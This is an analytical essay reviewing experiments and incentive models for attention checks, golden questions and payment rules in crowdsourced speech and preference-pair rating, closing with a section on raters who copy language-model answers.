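Detecting careless workers can't explain why the spoken-message group did so well. Deutsche Telekom's *Speech quality assessment in crowdsourcing* (2017), which describes the same experiment, reports that each group with checks supplied 24 ratings per recording. That is about 960 batches. The researchers rejected two of them and kept the same workers' other ratings. Removing ten ratings out of about 4,800 could hardly change the averages, so either the check made people work differently or the groups differed from the start.

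Detection may have helped a little in the group with the hard animal question, where the researchers rejected about 5% of the batches. Some of those rejections were probably false alarms, because the question tests memory as well as attention.

The message could have worked by reminding workers that someone was checking or by telling them that careful work mattered. It was also the only check that used just the ordinary rating scale, so workers had to listen to every recording in case the voice interrupted. The easy animal question also appeared in every batch but improved the ratings only slightly, which suggests that the presence of a check alone is not enough. Testing whether the appeal for careful work mattered would require another group that heard the same instruction without the appeal.

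The statistical evidence is weaker than Naderi and colleagues reported. They found a significant difference (p = 0.023) between the 35 kinds of distortion in the spoken-message group and the 27 in the group without checks. But their test treated 27 as an exact benchmark, although chance affected that number too. An ordinary comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.10.

The group without checks also failed to finish its ratings in time. Averages of fewer ratings are noisier, which makes the error larger even if people listen just as carefully. If individual ratings of a recording have a standard deviation of one point, getting 12 ratings per recording instead of 24 would be enough to raise the error from 0.375 to 0.426. However, Naderi and colleagues plotted the results by number of ratings, and judged by eye that the spoken-message group needed fewer people to match the laboratory.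 Missing ratings can't explain the low figure of 27, because they widen the margins of error and make agreement easier.

Some differences from the laboratory had little to do with attention. In all four groups, online scores for nine of the 50 kinds of distortion differed from the laboratory's by about half a point. Workers were especially likely to give lower ratings to recordings with the narrow frequency range of an old telephone line. Their phones or surroundings may have been responsible, and no attention check would correct for those.

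Most of the workers were students, and many had already taken part in laboratory studies. Naderi and colleagues warned that workers on such a new platform might not yet have much reason to cheat, and expected checks to have larger effects on more experienced workers. That is plausible, but experienced workers might also learn to wait for the voice and ignore the rest.

### Working harder while someone is checking

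Accuracy can depend on whether people think someone is checking, as an experiment from long before online rating shows. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, hired 18 students at $1.50 an hour to watch film of mothers with their children and use a code to record what happened. The researchers had secretly prepared an answer key for all of the film, so they could measure accuracy even when the students believed nobody could.

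After training, the researchers told six students that there would be no more checks. They told another six that a random fifth of the record sheets would be checked later, and the last six that only certain sessions would be checked and that these would be announced.

Average agreement with the key fell by 16 percentage points as soon as training ended, and it fell clearly in all three groups. Students with announced checks were more accurate in the checked sessions than before or after them. Reid's earlier experiment, *Reliability assessment of observation data* (1970), also found a marked drop for every observer once they thought nobody could check their accuracy. According to Taplin and Reid, that drop averaged 25 points.

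These drops may not be entirely due to reduced effort, because coaching also stopped when training ended. But coaching can't explain why accuracy rose again in the announced sessions. Golden questions that raters recognise have the same weakness as announced sessions.

The threat of random checks did not keep accuracy at its training level, and the three groups did not differ significantly overall. Each group had six people, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The students also had no bonus to lose, so random checks might work better when pay depends on the results.

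*Effect of being observed on the reliability of responses* (Naderi, Wechsung and Möller, 2015) compared two online studies that used the same hidden measure of reliability. Workers gave more consistent answers in the study that also had a noticeable check. This fits the idea that people work harder when they know they are being watched, but the two studies may have differed in other ways.

Shamon and Berning's randomised experiment more cleanly separates the effect of seeing a check from the effect of removing people who fail it. They asked their German respondents about fair pay in several formats and used the answers to calculate a quality score from 0 to 1, which combines reliability and validity. They measured the first effect by comparing everyone who saw checks with everyone who didn't, and the second by then removing those who failed.

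| | No checks | Checks, everyone included | Checks, those who failed removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid panel, checks with an explanation | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.631 |
| Paid panel, checks without an explanation | 0.565 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Volunteers, checks with an explanation | 0.632 | 0.667 | Almost nobody failed |

Among paid participants, seeing the explained checks raised quality by 0.012, and removing those who failed raised it by another 0.054. Among volunteers, all of the 0.035 gain came from seeing the checks. This suggests that detection matters more when some people take part mainly for the money, while a check can still encourage people who are already fairly careful. However, Shamon and Berning did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. Each score came from fewer than 200 people, so a gain as small as 0.012 could easily be due to chance.

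Even a large randomised trial can fail to separate the two effects. In *Quality control questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk)*, Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2021) offered workers $1.10 to complete questionnaires about alcohol, depression and anxiety. One group had no checks. Another first had to pass two instructional manipulation checks (IMCs) and a question about whether they had travelled to or done business with Latveria, a fictional country from Marvel comics. The survey ended without pay for anyone who failed. In that group, 189 people failed and 270 completed the survey.

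People who passed the checks and completed the survey scored much lower than the group without checks. The checks may have removed careless people or made the others more careful. Agley and colleagues could not tell which, but their figures allow a rough test. If the group without checks contained the same share of people who would have failed, 41%, and the checks had no effect on anyone else, the scores of those 41% would have to account for the whole difference.

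| Questionnaire (highest possible score) | Average without checks | Average with checks | Average needed among people who would have failed | Average from random clicking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol (46) | 13.6 | 9.1 | 20 | 23 |
| Depression (27) | 10.2 | 7.2 | 15 | 13.5 |
| Anxiety (21) | 8.6 | 6.7 | 11 | 10.5 |

The averages needed are close to what random clicking would produce, so detection alone could explain the results. Some deterrence is still possible, and people who failed might really have been more depressed or anxious. But the trial gives no reason to think the checks made anyone more careful.

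### Golden recordings and repeatable scores

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) sets standards for telephone networks. Its Recommendation P.808 describes how to collect speech ratings online, from people using their own devices in their own surroundings, as a complement to laboratory tests. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, built a program that runs these online tests on Mechanical Turk.

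Each submission contained about a dozen recordings to rate, along with several checks. One check was a golden item, a recording whose correct rating the researchers already knew. Another was an instructed item like the spoken message in the 2015 experiment. The program also tested whether workers were wearing headphones properly and whether their surroundings were quiet enough.

Workers had to pass only one of the two attention checks, the instructed item, for the program to accept their submission. The golden item only determined whether the researchers used the ratings.

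Naderi and Cutler ran the same test on five separate days, with about 89 new workers each day. The workers rated noisy speech and the output of four AI models that try to remove the noise. If people are listening properly, each of these five versions should get a similar average score from day to day. They measured this agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical across days and close to 0 when they hardly agree.

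Agreement between runs was 0.705 among submissions that passed the golden item but only 0.063 among those that failed. The check appears very effective, although Naderi and Cutler warned that the groups were unequal in size and that their figures could not show the exact effect of each check.

All the filters together removed about 11% of submissions, so at most about one submission failed the golden item for every eight that passed. Averages of fewer ratings vary more from run to run, even if each rating is just as good. If all the disagreement among submissions that passed came from chance variation in individual ratings, having an eighth as many ratings would by itself have lowered agreement from 0.705 to about 0.23.

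Naderi and Cutler also measured each model's improvement over the noisy speech from the same run, because workers in some runs gave slightly higher scores to everything. On this more informative measure, agreement was 0.899 among submissions that passed and 0.281 among those that failed. Having fewer ratings would by itself lower agreement from 0.899 only to about 0.53, so the golden item probably did identify worse ratings, but the failed group's small size accounts for much of the difference. The result comes from only five versions of the speech.

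A rater who listens carefully could still fail a golden recording because of poor headphones, a noisy room or a hearing problem. This may be an advantage for the people running the test, because they don't want those ratings either, but it makes a failure weaker evidence of carelessness.

Across the five runs, only eight submissions, less than 2% of the total, failed the instructed item. Naderi and Cutler believed that including an example in the training had greatly reduced the number of failures. Eight submissions were too few for them to calculate meaningful scores for the group that failed.

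They did not conclude that the instructed item was useless, because earlier experiments suggested that including it makes people more careful. But all five runs included it, so their own data can't show whether it had that effect.

### Golden questions against instructed items

Liu and colleagues tested the two kinds of check on preference pairs, so their experiment is the closest of the three to the rating work used to train chatbots. They recruited 90 people through Prolific and gave each nine pairs, of which seven were ordinary items and two were checks. Raters had to choose the safer response, meaning the one less likely to harm or offend society.

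For 45 raters, the checks were two golden questions, which Liu and colleagues had chosen with a reward model. The other 45 saw the same two pairs of responses, but each prompt had an extra sentence telling them that it was an attention check and which response to select to get the bonus. Using the same pairs was a good decision, because the choice of pairs could not explain any difference between the groups.

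Everyone knew before starting that they could earn a bonus worth half their base pay. The task description said that the bonus depended only on the attention check, which would look similar to the other questions. Liu and colleagues then compared people who got both checks right with people who got at least one wrong, using their accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs.

| Kind of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
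| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed items | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues concluded that golden questions are better at identifying good raters. The gap was larger, but only by 4.1 percentage points, which over seven pairs is less than a third of one answer per rater.

Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. If 30 people passed and 15 failed in each group, and each person's seven answers were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps would be about 6 percentage points. The observed 4.1 points is only about 0.7 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two. A different split between passes and failures among the 45 people in each group would not raise the figure much above 0.8.

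On the same assumptions, the 11.1-point gap for golden questions is about 2.6 standard errors and the 7.0-point gap for instructed items is about 1.7. This doesn't show that only golden questions work, and the same caution applies to comparing the people who passed and failed the original IMC in 2009. A study would need roughly 1,500 raters, each judging seven pairs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.1 points between the two gaps.

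The instructed items also had a flaw that may have made them look worse. The main instruction was to choose the safer response, but Liu and colleagues chose at random which response the added sentence would name. In one published example, raters have to select the response that suggests ways to hurt an ex on social media. A careful person could fail by following the main instruction, as with the contradictory checks in the German and Swedish surveys. Each such failure would raise the average accuracy of those who failed and shrink the gap between them and those who passed.

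Golden questions require the same judgement as the ordinary pairs, so an attentive rater who misunderstands "safer", or who honestly disagrees with the recorded answers, will tend to do badly on both. Instructed items don't test that judgement. A larger gap for golden questions therefore doesn't prove that they are better at finding careless people.

Passing was also a rough measure of attention. Someone flipping a coin would get two golden questions right a quarter of the time, so the group that passed probably included some guessers. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) argues for statistical methods that allow for errors in such checks. Ignoring these errors usually makes the gap between careful and careless people look smaller than it is.

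The seven ordinary pairs were mostly easy, because Liu and colleagues used only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded answer more than a 90% chance of being preferred. People who failed the golden questions still got about four in five of these pairs right. If those who passed were always careful and those who failed sometimes guessed at random, then those who failed judged about 74% of the pairs carefully, and a company that dismissed them would lose a good deal of honest work.

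Not all the pairs were clear, either. In one, a user asks how to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One response says there is no legal way, while the other mentions options such as public-domain works. A careful rater could consider either response safer, so some of the recorded mistakes may have been honest disagreements.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that golden questions influence raters' behavior more than instructed items do. Testing this requires comparing all the raters in each group. Comparing those who passed with those who failed isn't enough, because raters might have been equally careful under both kinds of check while one kind sorted them better. Assuming the same split of 30 and 15, overall accuracy was 88.5% with golden questions and 88.0% with instructed items, which doesn't suggest a difference in effort.

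The experiment also cannot show whether checks and bonuses make raters more careful. Every rater faced a check and could earn a bonus, so there was no comparison group without them.

Liu and colleagues could still use their data to study deterrence. Raters in the instructed group could see which questions affected the bonus, and had no financial reason to be careful after answering them. Because each rater saw the pairs in random order, the researchers could test whether accuracy dropped after the last labelled check. A drop in this group but not in the golden-question group would suggest that hiding the checks keeps raters careful.

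With only nine pairs, raters had almost no chance to learn what golden questions look like. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who rate pairs for weeks and may come to recognise the golden questions.

### Evidence since 2025

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the Prolific experiment. Recent projects report how raters did on their checks, but they generally check everyone. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, for example, reports how many people the project removed but has no unchecked group for comparison.

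Many raters can fail an attention check even when they are offered a bonus for passing. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes a project that spent almost £800 on human evaluation of AI-written summaries. The researchers prescreened the workers, ran several pilots and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be simple and easy to see, but only 24% passed. Two language models passed the same check, so it was not impossible.

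The paper concludes that online workers are unsuited to evaluating long texts when the task may involve subjective judgement. One project isn't enough to support so broad a conclusion, but it fits Krosnick's account of satisficing, in which harder tasks lead people to take more shortcuts. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the result doesn't show whether it helped, and even fewer people might have passed without it.

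*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) shows that IMCs, which tell raters which answers to select, can reveal little about their judgement. In the project it describes, raters labelled German TikTok comments to help detect hate speech. The researchers mixed in about ten IMCs per 100 items in the entry test and three per 100 in the main round.

The entry test required at least 80% accuracy on these checks. One person failed by getting one of three wrong. Another passed the checks, but their average agreement with the other raters on one of the two questions about each comment was only 0.13 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers dropped both.

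The second person may have looked out for instructions and paid little attention to the comments, in which case the checks failed to catch a careless rater. Or they may have read every comment carefully and interpreted the question differently. The IMCs could not distinguish these possibilities, because they tested only whether the person had read the instruction. In the main round, all six remaining raters got every check right, so the researchers could not use the checks to tell them apart.

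## How many golden questions to use and how to pay on them

The Prolific experiment used two golden questions and a single bonus. A small extension of the guessing model, in which θ is the share of pairs a rater judges properly, shows how well such a test sorts raters and how much care the bonus buys. Careful people sometimes slip, so assume that 95% of the properly judged pairs match the known answer. Then:

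chance of a right answer = 0.95 × θ + 0.5 × (1 − θ) = 0.5 + 0.45θ

A rater who judges half the pairs properly therefore gets 72.5% of golden questions right.

### Pass rates and their price

The chance of passing follows from the binomial distribution. For example, a half-careful rater has a 4% chance of getting all ten golden questions right and a 15% chance of getting exactly nine right, so the rater has a 19% chance of passing if the pass mark is nine.

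| Pass mark | θ = 1 | θ = 0.8 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 2 | 90% | 74% | 53% | 25% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 91% | 58% | 19% | 1% |
| At least 17 of 20 | 98% | 70% | 16% | 0.1% |
| At least 90 of 100 | 99% | 16% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

With a two-question test, a quarter of the guessers and half of the half-careful raters pass. A ten-question test catches nearly all the guessers but still fails 9% of careful raters. Increasing the test to 20 questions mostly helps careful raters, whose failure rate falls to 2%. Neither the ten-question nor the 20-question test reliably catches a rater who guesses on a fifth of the pairs. That rater's average accuracy is 86%, just above the 85% needed to pass the 20-question test, and it takes about 100 questions to tell them apart from a careful rater.

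A company can learn little from a pass mark unless it knows how well careful people do on the same questions. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI softly rejected candidates for the InstructGPT project of 2022 if they agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. If careful people agreed with the researchers on 95% of pairs, a candidate with θ = 0.56 would average 75%. If the pairs were more divisive and careful people agreed on only 80%, a candidate would need θ = 0.83 to average 75%.

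Raters are paid for the time they spend on golden questions, which produce no new labels. If a comparison takes three minutes and the pay is $20 an hour, each golden question costs $1 per rater, and a 20-question test costs $20. That is a small share of the wages of someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, but a fifth of the wages of someone who leaves after 80 real pairs. Some software engineers reportedly earn about $280 for an hour-long comparison, so 20 golden questions would cost about $5,600 per engineer.

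Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred. A company can spread them over several weeks and hold back a rater's labels until it has enough results to judge them. If one in every 20 items is a golden question, it would have 20 results after the rater labels 400 items.

### How much effort a bonus buys

So far θ has been a fixed trait, but a rater who knows about the bonus can choose it. Take the base pay as 1 and the bonus for getting both golden questions right as 0.5, the same proportions as on Prolific. Let the cost of effort to the rater be kθ²/2. Squaring θ means that each further increase in care costs more than the last, and k measures how burdensome this rater finds the work. The rater's expected gain is:

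0.5 × (0.5 + 0.45θ)² − kθ²/2

A little more effort is worthwhile as long as it adds more to the expected bonus than to the cost. The expected bonus rises at a rate of 0.225 + 0.2025θ, and the cost rises at a rate of kθ. Setting the two equal gives the best choice:

θ = 0.225 / (k − 0.2025)

θ cannot exceed 1, so anyone with a k below about 0.43 judges every pair properly. With k = 0.8, judging everything properly costs the rater 0.4, and the best choice is θ = 0.38. The rater gains 0.17 that way, compared with 0.13 from pure guessing and 0.05 from full care. Being careful throughout would leave this rater worse off than flipping a coin.

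Doubling the bonus to 1 doubles the rate at which the expected bonus rises with θ, to 0.45 + 0.405θ. The formula then gives θ = 1.14, which is above the maximum of 1, so the rater judges everything properly. Effort more than doubles because a right answer to one question is worth more when the other is likely to be right too. But k is an invented number, and real raters differ. With the original bonus of 0.5, a rater with k = 0.4 would judge everything properly, while one with k = 1.6 would have a θ of only 0.16.

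Asking more golden questions can work as well as paying more, but if the test is strict and the bonus modest, some raters may give up. With ten questions, a pass mark of nine and the same bonus of 0.5, the rater with k = 0.8 does best at θ = 0.97, because a guesser now has almost no chance of the bonus. The rater gains only 0.06 by taking that much care. At k = 1 the bonus no longer covers the effort needed to pass, and the best choice falls to about θ = 0.06. With the two-question test, the same rater would still choose θ = 0.28.

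Recognisable golden questions weaken the incentive as well as the test. Suppose the rater has an even chance of recognising each of the two golden questions and is always careful with the ones they recognise. The chance of a right answer becomes:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.45θ) = 0.725 + 0.225θ

The expected bonus now rises at a rate of only 0.163 + 0.051θ. With k = 0.8, the best θ for the rest of the work drops from 0.38 to 0.22, while the chance of passing rises from 45% to 60%. Doubling the bonus would raise θ only to 0.47, still short of 1. A rater who recognises every golden question passes 90% of the time however they do the rest of the work, so the bonus gives them no reason to put effort into it.

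### Trimming effort towards the pass mark

A long test lets raters work less and still probably pass. If a rater's accuracy is fixed and above the pass mark, the chance of failing shrinks exponentially as the number of golden questions, n, increases. A rater who can choose how hard to work will therefore put in less effort and let their accuracy fall closer to the pass mark. Ordinary statistics would miss this effect because they treat accuracy as fixed.

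The next table shows this for the rater with k = 0.8, a bonus of 0.5 and a pass mark of 85%. The last column is for a rater whose accuracy stays at 90%.

| Golden questions | Best θ | Accuracy at that θ | Chance of failing | Chance of failing at a fixed 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.91 | 91% | 11% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 90% | 4% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 87% | 1% | Less than one in a million |

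Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this result for tests that estimate θ from the golden answers. They measured uncertainty by the variance of the pass-or-fail result, which is close to the chance of failing when that chance is small. With the best possible pass mark and bonus, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). They also showed that no test with a single bonus can guarantee a faster rate. Going from 100 questions to 1,000 therefore cuts the variance by a factor of only about four, as it does in the table.

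The rate comes from the rater's own calculation. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the rater's expected score exceeds the pass mark, and let φ(z) be the height of the bell curve at that point. Scores vary less in a longer test, so a little more effort raises the chance of passing by an amount proportional to √n × φ(z). The rater stops where:

bonus × √n × φ(z) = cost of a little more effort

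The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so φ(z) must shrink like 1/√n. The bell curve φ(z) falls off as e^(−z²/2), so z grows only like √(log n). The chance of failing is the area in the tail of the curve, roughly φ(z)/z, so it shrinks like 1/√(n log n).

The variance matters to the company because Liu and colleagues assume that raters are risk-averse, meaning they would accept somewhat lower average pay to avoid a gamble. The company therefore has to pay them extra for the risk of losing the bonus through bad luck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if raters cared only about their average pay, one golden question would be enough in theory.

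Risk aversion is probably negligible for small bonuses. Someone with a monthly income of $2,000 and a fairly typical dislike of risk would pay about $11 more than the expected loss to avoid a 10% chance of losing a $500 bonus, but only about a thousandth of a cent more if the bonus were 50 cents. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, defend ignoring risk aversion because online workers do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so their good and bad luck soon averages out. Risk aversion matters more when workers who fail a test lose the job.

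The claim that one question is enough has a practical flaw, even for raters who don't mind risk. To get full care from the rater with k = 0.8 using a single question, the company would need to offer a bonus of 1.78, which a careful rater would win 95% of the time. To keep average total pay at 1.4, enough to cover the old base pay and the cost of effort, it would have to set base pay at −0.29, so a rater who missed the bonus would owe the company money. Shah and Zhou note that platforms let companies pay workers but not fine them. Using more golden questions avoids this problem by making the bonus harder to win by luck.

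Liu and colleagues also assume that raters can adjust their effort in tiny steps, and that each additional step is at least as burdensome as the one before. If raters could choose only between a few levels, such as reading everything or nothing, they couldn't trim their effort slightly, and the exponential rate would return. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who prove a similar result for repeated pairs, consider a continuous choice more natural. This seems right for most raters, since they can skim more or less carefully, but clicking without reading is closer to an all-or-nothing choice.

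Raters in the model also know the pass mark and how their effort affects their score, and they work equally hard on golden and ordinary items. Few real raters could calculate the best θ, but people who rate pairs for months can learn roughly how little they can read and still pass. The theorem describes how fast uncertainty shrinks as a test gets longer, so a company cannot use it to work out whether it needs 20 questions or 200. The Prolific experiment did not test the theorem, because everyone had just two golden questions.

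### Paying for each right answer

A company can pay raters in proportion to the share of golden questions they get right, instead of paying a single bonus for reaching a pass mark. One unlucky answer then lowers a rater's pay slightly, whereas with a pass mark it could lose them the whole bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared what a company gains under different payment rules with what it would gain if it could observe effort directly. With n golden questions, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√(n log n) under a single bonus and like 1/n under proportional pay, which is the fastest rate any payment rule can achieve.

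If the company cannot cut the base pay, proportional pay can cost more than a bonus with a pass mark for the same θ. In the running example with 20 golden questions, a bonus of 0.5 and a pass mark of 17 gave θ = 0.91. Proportional pay with the same maximum of 0.5 would give only θ = 0.28, because a pure guesser already collects half of it. To reach 0.91, the company would have to raise the maximum to 1.61, and the rater would earn 1.46 on average from the golden questions alone.

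If proportional pay replaces the base pay, it costs almost the same as the pass mark, under which a careful rater averages 1.45. A guesser would receive 0.81 instead of 1, and a careful rater's pay would vary less from one test to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.15. If the company also has to keep paying the base of 1, the total rises to 2.46, which is 70% more than under the pass mark.

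Another drawback of proportional pay, according to Liu and colleagues, is that it gives the company less control over how much effort each person chooses. With a pass mark, the company can set a minimum standard and remove people who fall below it.

### Double or nothing

Raters who are unsure of an answer usually guess, because a guess might earn something, unlike a blank. Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule that encourages them to skip instead. The company chooses a confidence threshold T and wants raters to answer only when their confidence exceeds it. Each golden question answered correctly multiplies the payment by 1/T, each one skipped leaves it unchanged, and a single one answered incorrectly reduces it to zero.

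With T = 1/2, three golden questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer. If a worker's confidence in an answer is c, answering multiplies their expected payment by c/T, while skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises the expected payment only when c is greater than T. Workers don't know which questions are golden, so they should apply the same rule to all of them.

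Wiping out the whole payment for one mistake seems extreme, but Shah and Zhou proved that no milder rule will do. They started from a weak requirement, that a worker whose every attempted golden answer is wrong should receive only the minimum, which can be zero. To make workers skip at the right point, someone with a confidence of exactly T must expect the same payment from answering as from skipping:

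T × (payment if right) + (1 − T) × (payment if wrong) = payment if skipped

If a worker gets one golden question wrong and skips the others, the requirement sets the payment at zero. Now suppose the worker answers one of the skipped questions. The right-hand side of the equation is zero and payments can't be negative, so the payment must be zero whether the new answer is right or wrong. Repeating this step for the remaining questions shows that one mistake always forfeits everything above the minimum.

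The rule pays guessers very little. On questions with two options, a rater who guesses every answer would earn half the maximum on average under proportional pay. Under this rule, the average falls to 1/2ⁿ of the maximum with n golden questions, which is less than a thousandth when n is ten.

Preference pairs need a higher threshold than the one in the example. A rater's best guess between two responses always has at least an even chance of being right, so a threshold of 1/2 would never give the rater a reason to skip. A threshold of 3/4 would work. With ten golden questions and a maximum payment of 80 cents, a rater who skipped every question would then earn 4.5 cents.

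A careful rater who answers everything with 95% accuracy has a 40% chance of losing the whole payment, and averages 48 cents. Skipping helps if the rater knows which answers are doubtful. If the rater is certain, and right, about nine-tenths of the pairs and completely undecided about the rest, skipping the undecided ones raises the average to 62 cents and removes the risk of getting nothing. Skipping does not protect a rater who is confident in an answer that the company has marked wrong. Shah and Zhou designed the rule for objective questions, such as whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge. On divisive pairs, it would penalize honest disagreement more severely than any ordinary pass mark.

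They tested the rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks involving images, text or speech. For each task, 35 workers answered in the usual format and were paid a fixed amount per right answer, 35 could skip questions and were paid under the new rule, and 35 used a version with several levels of confidence. Workers who could skip made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted. In the five multiple-choice tasks, majority vote also usually produced more accurate labels, often with half as many errors or fewer, at a similar or lower cost.

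Only the workers on the new payment rule could skip questions, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the rule from the effect of skipping. A group with a skip button and ordinary pay would have shown how much the payment rule contributed. Shah and Zhou warned that people who use a payment rule for only a few minutes and for little money may not fully understand it. They expected the incentives to matter more when workers use the rule for a long time.

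### Checking answers against other raters

All these rules need known answers. Another approach, which economists call peer prediction, is to pay raters for agreeing with each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several such schemes as ways to encourage truthful answers when nobody can observe the truth directly.

Agreement between raters is poor evidence of care if they can agree on something easier to judge than quality. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied students who grade each other's essays. Students can see an essay's length and formatting at a glance, and if they all grade on those, they will agree without reading it. A company likewise can't tell from agreement alone what its raters are judging. Gao and colleagues proved that no general scheme based only on raters' reports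 can guarantee that honest, careful work is the most rewarding option for everyone.

They compared this with spot checks, in which a trusted expert also judges a random share of the items. Golden questions are spot checks for which the expert has done the work in advance. If the company pays a flat amount for the unchecked items, the share it needs to check is:

share checked = cost of care per item / extra reward for care on a checked item

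Suppose judging a pair properly costs a rater 9 cents' worth of effort, and the reward for matching the expert is $1. A careful rater matches 95% of the time, and a rater who always picks the longer response matches 70% of the time, so care adds 25 cents to the expected reward on a checked pair. The company therefore has to check at least 36% of the pairs for the expected gain to cover the effort. If the rater's alternative were to flip a coin, which matches half the time, the company would need to check only 20%.

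Suppose the company also pays $1 for agreement with another rater on every unchecked pair. If everyone picks the longer response, they always agree with each other. If everyone is careful, they agree on about 90% of pairs, because they make occasional mistakes. The company would have to check 54% of the pairs before a careful group earned more, after the cost of effort, than a group that went by length. It would have to check 72% to persuade one person to be careful while everyone else went by length. Adding payments for agreement has made it harder to get raters to be careful. Gao and colleagues proved that this happens under every general scheme they knew of, given fairly natural conditions.

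*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this verdict depends on restrictive assumptions. Gao and colleagues fixed the reward for each item, but a company can check fewer items if it pays more for each one it checks. In the example, a $2 reward would halve the share from 36% to 18%. Companies can also pay raters by rank, which can be cheaper than proportional pay when fines are impossible. Gao and colleagues also assumed that all careless raters see exactly the same low-effort signal.

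In a simulation with 50 raters and 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues ranked raters by how often they agreed with others who did the same task. When the goal was moderately high effort, this motivated raters as cheaply as checking more than 60% of the tasks against the truth. It worked much worse when everyone made little effort, because each rater's score then depended on other raters' guesses.

Careless raters in the simulation answered at random, so they had no way to agree on a shortcut. Xu and colleagues concede that signals that take little effort to judge, such as how authoritative a chatbot's response sounds, are a serious problem for this approach. Experiments with real people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several in which people answered truthfully and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers.

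Paying raters for agreement on preference pairs can reward careless ones who rely on the same signals, such as length and tone. It also penalises people with minority views, however carefully they read. A company could still use agreement to decide whose work an expert should review, but golden questions in which the longer response is worse are a safer basis for pay.

### When the company supplies a suggested answer

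Some companies show raters an AI model's answer and ask them to correct it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proved that paying these raters for accuracy becomes prohibitively expensive as the model improves. When the model is good, a rater who accepts every answer is right nearly all the time, so careful reading barely raises their score.

In the paper's simplest example, a rater who makes effort e catches a share e of the model's mistakes, at a cost to the rater of e²/2. If the company pays R for each right answer and the model is wrong a share p of the time, the rater's best choice is e = R × p. To get the rater to catch half of the mistakes, R has to be 5 when the model is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Pass marks and other nonlinear pay rules can slow the growth in R as the model improves, but they can't stop it. Ordinary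 golden questions can't stop it either, because the model gets nearly all of those right too.

Yin and colleagues propose planting wrong suggestions in a random share of the items and paying a bonus only when the rater corrects one. If the company plants mistakes in 10% of the items and pays 5 for each correction, the rater's best choice is e = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, however accurate the model is. The average bonus is only 0.25 per item. The planted mistakes have to resemble the model's real ones, or raters will learn to spot them and accept everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the model's past mistakes that people corrected, although a very accurate model will have made few of them.

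## Raters who let a language model answer

Until recently, a right answer to a golden question suggested that the rater had read the pair. It suggests less if the rater can ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Suppose a rater pastes the blue-sky pair into a chatbot, which points out the false claim about the sea and recommends response A. The rater clicks A without reading either response. The answer matches the experts' label, so the rater passes, but the golden question has not tested whether the rater paid attention or made the judgement themselves.

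Copying a language model's answer may not matter much if the label records a fact. When a company wants to know whether a response contains an error, the model's answer may be as good as a person's, and the company has mainly wasted money by paying a rater when it could have asked the model itself. But if the label should record what people prefer, even a sensible copied answer is false, because it doesn't record the rater's own preference.

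Copied answers also distort the data differently from random ones. In the earlier example of the video game about overthrowing the government, careful raters chose the helpful response 34% of the time. If a third of them flipped coins instead, the share would rise to 39%, closer to an even split. If the same third copied a model that always preferred the refusal, it would fall to 23%. On a closer pair, copying could reverse the result. If a third of all raters, whatever their own views, copied a model that prefers B, a 60 to 40 majority for A would become a 60 to 40 majority for B.

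*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's choices with people's on 10,461 preference pairs. GPT-4's choices were more closely related to people's choices than two experts' choices were to each other, so labels copied from GPT-4 could look excellent. But after the researchers accounted for the choices from a second run of GPT-4, people still had more in common with each other than with GPT-4, which means their judgements shared something that GPT-4's answers left out. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might leave out less.

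### How often paid people use AI

The first estimates date from 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. Their classifier, trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, attributed 33% to 46% of the workers' 46 summaries to AI, depending on the confidence threshold. A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 Prolific workers had used AI for the same task. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these figures were probably higher than for most tasks at the time.

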